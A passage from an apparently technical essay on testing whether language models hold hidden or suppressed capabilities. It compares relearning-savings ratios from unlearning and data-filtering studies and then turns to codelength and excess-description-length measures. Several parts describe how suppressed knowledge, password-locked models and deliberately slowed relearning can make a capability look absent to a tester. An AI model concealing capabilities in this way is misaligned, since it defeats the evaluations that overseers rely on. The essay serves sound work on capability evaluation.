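where N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise, and α runs from 0 (the old weights) to 1 (noise alone). They repaired each damaged model by training it to copy the suppressed one. For Korean, relearning became steadily slower as α rose, and even an α of 0.2 had a noticeable effect. For arithmetic, α had to reach about 0.55 before relearning became much slower. The cost of relearning can therefore fall anywhere between the values for a hidden capability and an absent one, and any threshold has to cut through that range.

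### Models that never saw the data

Rathi and Radford compared three ways to keep medicine out of pre-training. Document filtering drops whole documents. Loss masking leaves medical tokens in the input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal replaces each medical token with a placeholder.

They express the effect as a slowdown in effective compute, which is the filtered model's actual compute divided by their estimate of the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and over 7,000 for token removal. The second figure probably involves some extrapolation, because their smallest model, with 61 million parameters, used only about 870 times less compute than the largest if the training data grew in proportion to model size.

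The savings in relearning were much smaller. Rathi and Radford used RMU to suppress medical knowledge in an unfiltered model. They fine-tuned this model and the filtered ones on medical text until each predicted it as well as the original unfiltered model, using the learning rate that got each there in the fewest steps. At 1.8 billion parameters, the suppressed model needed 1.5 times fewer tokens than the document-filtered model, 3 times fewer than the loss-masked one, and 13 times fewer than the one with tokens removed. The suppressed model started with a substantially higher loss than the filtered models, but its loss dropped steeply almost at once, while theirs fell gradually. A tester who looked only at performance before fine-tuning would have wrongly picked a filtered model as the one that knew medicine.

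The figures of 7,000 and 13 are compatible because effective compute covers all of pre-training, most of which is unrelated to medicine, whereas the fine-tuning text was entirely medical. Fine-tuning also had to repair the damage from RMU before the suppressed model could match the original, which took more training and lowered R.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) also found a wide gap, in a larger experiment. The researchers pre-trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on unfiltered text and others on text without documents about certain hazardous areas of biology. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents. For comparison, the researchers suppressed the same knowledge in the unfiltered model after training. They tested all the models with questions about related but harmless facts.

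The filtered models resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues put this at more than ten times what suppression after training withstands, which corresponds to an R above 10. The filtered models still answered well when a passage containing the answer came with the question, so they could read and use such material but lacked the knowledge itself. They are a good example of a fresh model that has the prerequisites without the capability.

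On the original multiple-choice benchmark, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. A model could reach a 45% target by learning to do this, without learning any biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other language models could answer from the answer choices alone. Even so, filtered models' scores often rose after training on deliberately false documents about biology. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. In a savings test, a fresh model that gained points this way would appear to be learning the task, and the test would underestimate how much training the task requires.

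The contrast was clearest after fine-tuning on text unrelated to biology, which quickly restored the suppressed knowledge but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. That text could not have taught the missing facts, so the suppressed model must have had them already.

### Testing on facts left out of the retraining

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) turned that reasoning into a general test. They object to using relearning time because it usually lacks a reliable baseline. If a model gives a fact correctly after 200 steps of training on it, the step count alone doesn't show whether the model recovered the fact or learned it afresh.

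Their solution is to split the supposedly removed facts at random into two sets, T and V. They retrain the model on T and test it only on V. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing those in T is no help in guessing those in V. The year of one event, for example, is little help with the year of another. If accuracy on V rises well above chance, the retraining can't have taught those answers, so they must still have been in the weights. Deeb and Roger used 628 facts for T and 157 for V in each run, mostly with Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They report

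recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For facts the model had learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods, as long as unlearning had done little harm to other knowledge. This rate slightly overstates recovery because it counts correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned model gets back to 52.8%. The recovery rate is then 88%, but the model has recovered only 79% of the original's advantage over chance.

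Two controls with invented birthdays test the method. The first was a model that had never learned the birthdays. After it was retrained on some of them, its best score on the rest was 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. But Deeb and Roger give a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and they kept the best result from several learning rates and passes through the data, which tends to select lucky scores.

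In the second control, the facts were definitely still in the model. The researchers trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birthdays until the model scored 98%. They then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide the birthdays, which cut accuracy to 35%. Retraining on some of the hidden birthdays raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The model scored 82% on birthdays it was supposed to keep, so retraining seems to have undone the hiding almost completely. The model that lacked the facts reached only 31%, so the test clearly distinguished the two.

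The results were less clear when Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then applied the standard unlearning methods. Recovery was high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods. If the original model scored close to 100%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 25%, so those two methods may have erased the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. The facts may also have survived but not been brought out by the retraining, which they say could happen if each fact were hidden in a separate place.

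The design doesn't require a fresh model once experimenters have shown that the facts are independent. But it works poorly for skills, because practising on half of a set of programming problems improves performance on the other half. Success on V would then no longer show that the skill was there before. For skills, experimenters still need to compare how much training is required when fine-tuning and when starting from scratch.

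### How far apart are hidden and absent capabilities?

The table gives R for the experiments that allow an estimate. In every row, the tested model had a capability that researchers had hidden.

| Study | Hidden capability | Fresh model | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Counting *a*, with *b* common in pre-training | Pre-trained to count *b* | 4.5–45 |
| Jain and colleagues | Counting *a*, with *b* rare in pre-training | Pre-trained to count *b* | 1.5 |
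| Jain and colleagues | Twists, for a target of 56% | Pre-trained without twists | Over 10 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biological knowledge | Document-filtered | Over 10 |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical knowledge | Document-filtered | 1.5 |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical knowledge | Loss-masked | 3 |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical knowledge | Tokens removed | 13 |

In all these cases the model with the hidden capability relearned faster than the fresh one learned, so the savings test ranks the two correctly. Setting a threshold is much harder, because a threshold of 10 would miss the hidden capability in at least three rows, and one of 100 would miss it in every row with a known upper value.

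A low threshold has the opposite problem. Suppose a tester tests the document-filtered model against the model that had medical tokens removed. Its R is 13 / 1.5, or about 8.7, although its creators meant both models to lack medical knowledge. That is higher than the R of 1.5 or 3 for the model with hidden medical knowledge in two other rows. The document filter probably let a good deal of medicine through, so the model's medical knowledge was not entirely absent. With the token-removal model as the fresh one, a threshold between 8.7 and 13 would classify all of them correctly, but nobody could have known that range beforehand.

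These ratios are also much smaller than the hundreds or thousands that comparisons with random weights can give, because most of the fresh models here already had the prerequisites. One exception was a control network trained from scratch in a version of the grammar experiment. Jain and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to the old task, and the old capability came back faster than the control network could learn it. The studies therefore support the savings test mainly in its more demanding form, and provide little evidence about where to put the threshold when the fresh model is a random twin.

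Developers can also make relearning slow on purpose. Some methods try to keep a model from learning particular material during fine-tuning, whether or not they erase what it already knows. Deeb and Roger tested a model trained with one such method. After a wide search over training settings, they recovered about as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. A tester who tried only one or two settings could have found that relearning took a lot of training and concluded that the knowledge was gone.

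### Engineered hiding and ordinary silence

In these experiments, the model had once shown each hidden capability openly, or researchers had written it into the weights. Researchers then suppressed it, usually with a short burst of training, so relearning only had to reverse a recent change. But when ordinary pre-training leaves a capability unexpressed, the model may never have produced the behaviour. Fine-tuning would then have no earlier state to restore, and might have to connect parts of the model that had never worked together. Password-locked models have the same limitation, because their creators trained them to show the capability only when given the password.

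The experiments suggest that the result depends on how a capability arises and how it becomes hidden. Unlearning affected facts learned in fine-tuning differently from facts learned in pre-training. How fast the grammar models recovered depended on what else they had been trained on, and whether the compiled models recovered depended on the learning rate. Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how well their result for deliberately hidden birthdays carries over to more natural cases. The savings test has therefore been fairly tested and has worked as a way to detect suppression, which makes it useful for checking whether unlearning has worked, but the evidence that it can detect capabilities nobody suppressed is much weaker.

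An experiment closer to the natural case could avoid suppression. Researchers might pre-train one model on English text plus Korean medical text, and another on the same English text plus Korean text about other subjects. If the first model failed medical questions in English, they could compare how much English medical training each model needed to reach the target. They would know exactly what each model had read, but they might still disagree about whether the first model already had the capability to answer in English. Without agreement on that, they would have no known answer to check the test against.

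## Can the savings be measured in bits, without a target score?

R can change a lot with the target score, as it did for the story models that had stopped writing twists. Codelength needs no target score because it measures the whole learning curve. It is the total number of bits needed to encode a dataset's labels with a model that learns from each label after predicting it.

### Adding up the loss

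A tester calculates codelength during ordinary fine-tuning:

1. Give the model the next example without its label, and note the probability p that it assigns to the correct label.
2. Add the loss, −log₂ p, to a running total.
3. Train the model on that example.
4. Repeat until every example has come up once.

With two possible labels, a model that has no idea gives each a probability of one half, so the first tweet costs 1 bit. Once the model gives correct labels a probability of 0.9, each tweet costs only 0.15 bits. As a formula,

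codelength = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where pᵢ₋₁ is the model's prediction after training on the first i − 1 examples.

Donoway and colleagues explain codelength with a story. Alice has a set of labelled tweets, and Bob has the same tweets without labels. They have identical copies of a model and agree on how to train it. Alice sends each label in a code based on the model's current prediction, so that likely labels take fewer bits. Bob decodes the label, and both train their copies on it. By the end, Bob has all the labels and can build Alice's trained model, although she never sent him any weights. The codelength is the length of her message.

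On a graph of loss against examples, the codelength is the area under the curve for the first pass through the data. Later passes use more compute but add nothing to the codelength, because Bob already has the labels. A model that learns faster has a smaller area under its curve, and the saving in bits is the fresh model's codelength minus the pre-trained model's. Calculating this saving requires training a fresh model for comparison, but not choosing a target score.

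Suppose a fresh model's loss falls in a straight line from 2 bits to 0.2 over 1,000 examples. Its average loss is 1.1 bits, so its codelength is 1,100 bits. A pre-trained model makes the same improvement in 10 examples and then stays at 0.2. Its first 10 labels take 11 bits and the other 990 take 198, for a total of 209, so pre-training has saved 891 bits.

The ratio of the two codelengths is about 5, even though the pre-trained model learned 100 times faster, because both totals include a loss of 0.2 bits per label that neither model learns to remove. If both runs continued to 10,000 examples at that loss, the ratio would fall to 1.4.

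### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues remove this unlearned part. They define

excess description length = codelength − n × L_test

where n is the number of training examples and L_test is the final model's held-out loss. In the example, n × L_test is 200 bits for both models, which leaves 900 for the fresh model and 9 for the pre-trained one. Donoway and colleagues interpret the excess as the predictive information that the model absorbed from the labels. A tester can calculate it from one training run and a test set, without a fresh model.

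The excess is closely related to R. It is the area between the learning curve and the final loss, and one can slice that area horizontally. If the loss only ever falls, the slice at loss s runs from the start of training to the point where the model reaches s. Its width is therefore C(s), the number of examples needed to reach s, and

excess = ∫ C(s) ds

from the final loss up to the starting loss. So the excess adds up the cost of every target loss in that range. If two models start and finish at the same losses, the ratio of their excesses is a weighted average of R(s), with more weight on the harder targets. In the example, R is 100 at every target, and so is the ratio of 900 to 9.

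The comparison can be misleading if the runs finish at different losses. The table shows the same two runs stopped after 100 examples.

| Examples | Model | Codelength (bits) | Final loss | Excess (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fresh | 191 | 1.82 | 9 |
| 100 | Pre-trained | 29 | 0.20 | 9 |
| 1,000 | Fresh | 1,100 | 0.20 | 900 |
| 1,000 | Pre-trained | 209 | 0.20 | 9 |

After 100 examples, both models have an excess of 9 bits, although one has finished learning and the other has barely begun. So a small excess alone does not show that a capability was latent. Donoway and colleagues compare the excess with the improvement in performance. In this example, the pre-trained model absorbs 5 bits for each 1-bit drop in its loss, and the fresh model absorbs 50.

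An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts n times the best loss that any model of the same design could reach from the total description length. If that loss is 0.2, the surplus after 100 examples is 171 bits for the fresh model and 9 for the pre-trained one, which ranks them correctly. But testers rarely know the best possible loss, and if they pick a value, they are again choosing a target score.

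One could also subtract the final model's loss on the training labels. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls the result regret, and *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses it to estimate how many bits it takes to describe the final model. The choice between training loss and held-out loss matters when a model memorises its data. Suppose the labels are 1,000 coin flips. No model can predict them, so the codelength is about 1,000 bits. If the model memorises them in later passes, its training loss drops to nearly zero and the regret is about 1,000 bits. Its held-out loss is still about 1 bit per label, so the excess is about zero.

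Measuring savings in bits also handles the earlier counterexample of models that memorise random strings faster after practice. Each label is scored before the model trains on it, so memorising faster saves no bits.

### Rules, concepts and formats

Donoway and colleagues use simple mathematical models to show how the excess behaves. One explains how a single example can elicit a capability. Suppose that, given the vague tweet prompt, GPT-4o-mini assigns equal probability to eight tasks, such as judging sentiment, grammar or topic, and that each would give a different answer for the first tweet. The correct answer then has a probability of one eighth and takes 3 bits to encode. After training on that example, GPT-4o-mini does the correct task.

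Donoway and colleagues also argue that a yes-or-no label can provide more than 1 bit, which is true of a surprising label. If only one of the eight tasks gives the answer "yes", a "yes" provides 3 bits and a "no" provides 0.19. A "yes" comes up only one time in eight, so the average is 0.54 bits. The average information a label gives about the rule cannot exceed the label's own entropy (its average codelength under the best possible code), though Donoway and colleagues mistakenly claim that it can. A two-way label provides at most 1 bit on average, so choosing among a million equally likely rules takes at least about 20 labels. If a model learns a task from three such labels, its starting weights must already have narrowed the options to a handful.

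Other tasks consist of many separate concepts. Donoway and colleagues compare learning them to collecting coupons, where a collector draws at random until they have one of every kind. If there are K equally common concepts and a model learns each from one example, the expected excess after n examples is about

K · Δ · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

where Δ is the loss that knowing a concept saves. With 100 concepts worth 2 bits each, the total levels off at 200 bits. The excess per example rises from 0.09 bits after 10 examples to 0.6 after about 180, and then falls.

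Bits can be more informative than examples for such tasks. Suppose a pre-trained model has already learned 90 of the 100 concepts. It still needs about 293 random examples, on average, to encounter the last 10, while a fresh model needs about 519 to encounter all 100. If the target requires every concept, R is only 1.8. The pre-trained model's excess levels off at 20 bits, a tenth of the fresh model's, which matches the tenth of the concepts it had left to learn.

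A model that quickly learns an answer format can look as if it has a latent skill. Suppose a model without the skill must also start each answer with a set phrase. Its loss is initially 10 bits on the phrase and 2 bits on the rest of the answer. It learns the phrase over 20 examples and the skill over 1,000, with each loss falling linearly to zero. After 100 examples its total loss has fallen by 85%, from 12 bits to 1.8, but it has learned only a tenth of the skill. Of its 110 bits of excess, 100 come from the phrase. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself, or teaching the format beforehand.

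### Do eliciting and teaching scale differently?

Donoway and colleagues claim that the excess per example falls steadily as the dataset grows when fine-tuning elicits a capability, but rises at first when fine-tuning teaches a new one. The straight-line example fits this pattern. Between 100 and 1,000 examples, the excess per example falls from 0.09 to 0.009 bits for the pre-trained model and rises from 0.09 to 0.9 bits for the fresh one.

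Donoway and colleagues summarise evidence from a companion paper, which tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. The two patterns appeared consistently across models and tasks, and shuffling the labels brought the excess close to zero. In the most useful experiment, the researchers first taught a model a skill such as multiplication. A task that had looked like teaching then looked like elicitation, and the amount of information involved fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

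*Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, extends the claim to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. It reports that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that a few bits in a single example were often enough to unlock much of a model's best performance. Its controlled experiments link these patterns to the model's prior knowledge.

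These interventions are good evidence that prior knowledge affects the excess. But a model that has just practised multiplication is more like a model with a suppressed skill than one whose pre-training left a skill unexpressed, so the results have much the same limits as the unlearning experiments.

The shape of the curve is also less reliable than its size. In the straight-line example, the pre-trained model's excess per example rises too, but only for the first 10 examples. A tester whose smallest dataset had 16 examples would miss the rise. In the format example, the excess per example falls from 5 bits at 20 examples to about 0.6 at 300, then rises to 1.1 at 1,000. A tester who stopped at 300 would see the pattern for elicitation in a model that had to learn the skill from nothing. A tester could make the opposite mistake with the model that knew 90 of the 100 concepts, because its excess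 per example rises and falls at the same points as the fresh model's, which is the pattern for teaching.

Some learning curves never produce the rise at all. If loss follows a power law from the first example, L = E + c · n^(−γ) with γ between 0 and 1, the excess per example is approximately

[c · γ / (1 − γ)] · n^(−γ)

This falls steadily whether the model is pre-trained or fresh. The rise appears only when learning starts more slowly than a power law allows.

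Without a fresh model, testers can't use the excess to tell a latent capability from an easy task either. Suppose the label depends only on whether a tweet contains a question mark, and a random network's loss falls in a straight line from 1 bit per tweet to zero over the first 50 tweets. Its excess is only 25 bits, and the excess per example shrinks as the dataset grows. This looks like elicitation, although R is 1. Testers can avoid the mistake by also measuring a fresh model's excess, but then they lose the method's main practical advantage.

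### Training only a few parameters

Another way to limit how much a model learns is to let only a few of its weights change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap to full fine-tuning, and that closing 95% of it took thousands to tens of thousands. An S-shaped curve fitted the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed across several model families, sizes and kinds of task, including for models trained to reason.

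A hundred 16-bit parameters can hold at most 1,600 bits, the same as 200 characters of plain text. The practical limit is probably lower. In *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) found that adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model, store about two bits per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters would store about 200 bits. Whatever else the model needs for the task must come from the weights that stayed fixed. Because the parameters were chosen at random, the choice of which ones to train adds no information about the task, whereas picking the best 100 out of a billion could add about 2,500 bits.

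Still, the result is not a savings ratio. Both scores in the performance gap come from a pre-trained model, so the gap doesn't measure how much a fresh model would gain from 100 trained parameters. A random network would surely gain very little on most language tasks. A data-filtered model would be a more useful control, because it might gain nearly as much as the original.

A model may also recover half of a performance gap without any skill at the task. Suppose a model scores 0% on four-option questions because it never answers with a letter, and full fine-tuning raises its score to 50%. If training 100 parameters only teaches it to output a random letter, it will score about 25% and recover half the gap.

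*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* compares Qwen2.5-Instruct models of different sizes, fine-tuned on just 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The fine-tuning recovered much of the reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter model, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models gained little or got worse. Since the 29 solutions were not enough to teach the smaller models the skill, the largest probably had most of it already, although it may also have been a better learner.

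The smaller models' held-out loss improved even when their reasoning did not. They may have learned the style of the solutions, which makes the text easier to predict without helping to solve problems. This would still count as learning if measured by codelength. Reaching a target score at least shows that the model can do the task, so testers who measure bits should report scores as well.

### What else changes the number of bits

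The excess depends on the training algorithm, as R does. If a lower learning rate made the pre-trained model take 100 examples instead of 10, its excess would be 90 bits instead of 9, even though its starting weights were the same. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence meaningful, because algorithms differ in how efficiently they learn from data, but they advise using the same algorithm throughout a comparison.

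Batch size has a similar effect. With batches of 64, the pre-trained model in the example has its starting loss of 2 bits on each of the first 64 examples, because it hasn't been updated yet. Even if it learns everything from the first update, its excess is 115 bits instead of 9. The fresh model's excess rises only from 900 to about 957, so the ratio falls from 100 to 8. Testers looking for a latent capability should therefore use very small batches, at least at the start.

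A more thorough method retrains the model on all the earlier examples before it predicts each new label. This usually takes too much compute, so researchers retrain after each block of examples instead. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) compares codelength-based estimates with those from a different coding scheme, in which a teacher model guides the training. The codelength-based estimates are typically several times larger, so the absolute number of bits is hard to interpret unless testers name the scheme.

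If testers shuffle the examples, the order adds noise but doesn't change the expected codelength. Ordering the examples from easy to hard could change it, so both models should get them in the same order.

Noise is the biggest problem when the excess is small, as it should be for a latent capability. If the loss on individual labels has a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, the total over 1,000 labels has a standard deviation of about 16 bits, which would obscure an excess of 9 bits. With only 50 labels, the standard deviation falls to about 3.5 bits, while the pre-trained model's excess is still 9 bits.
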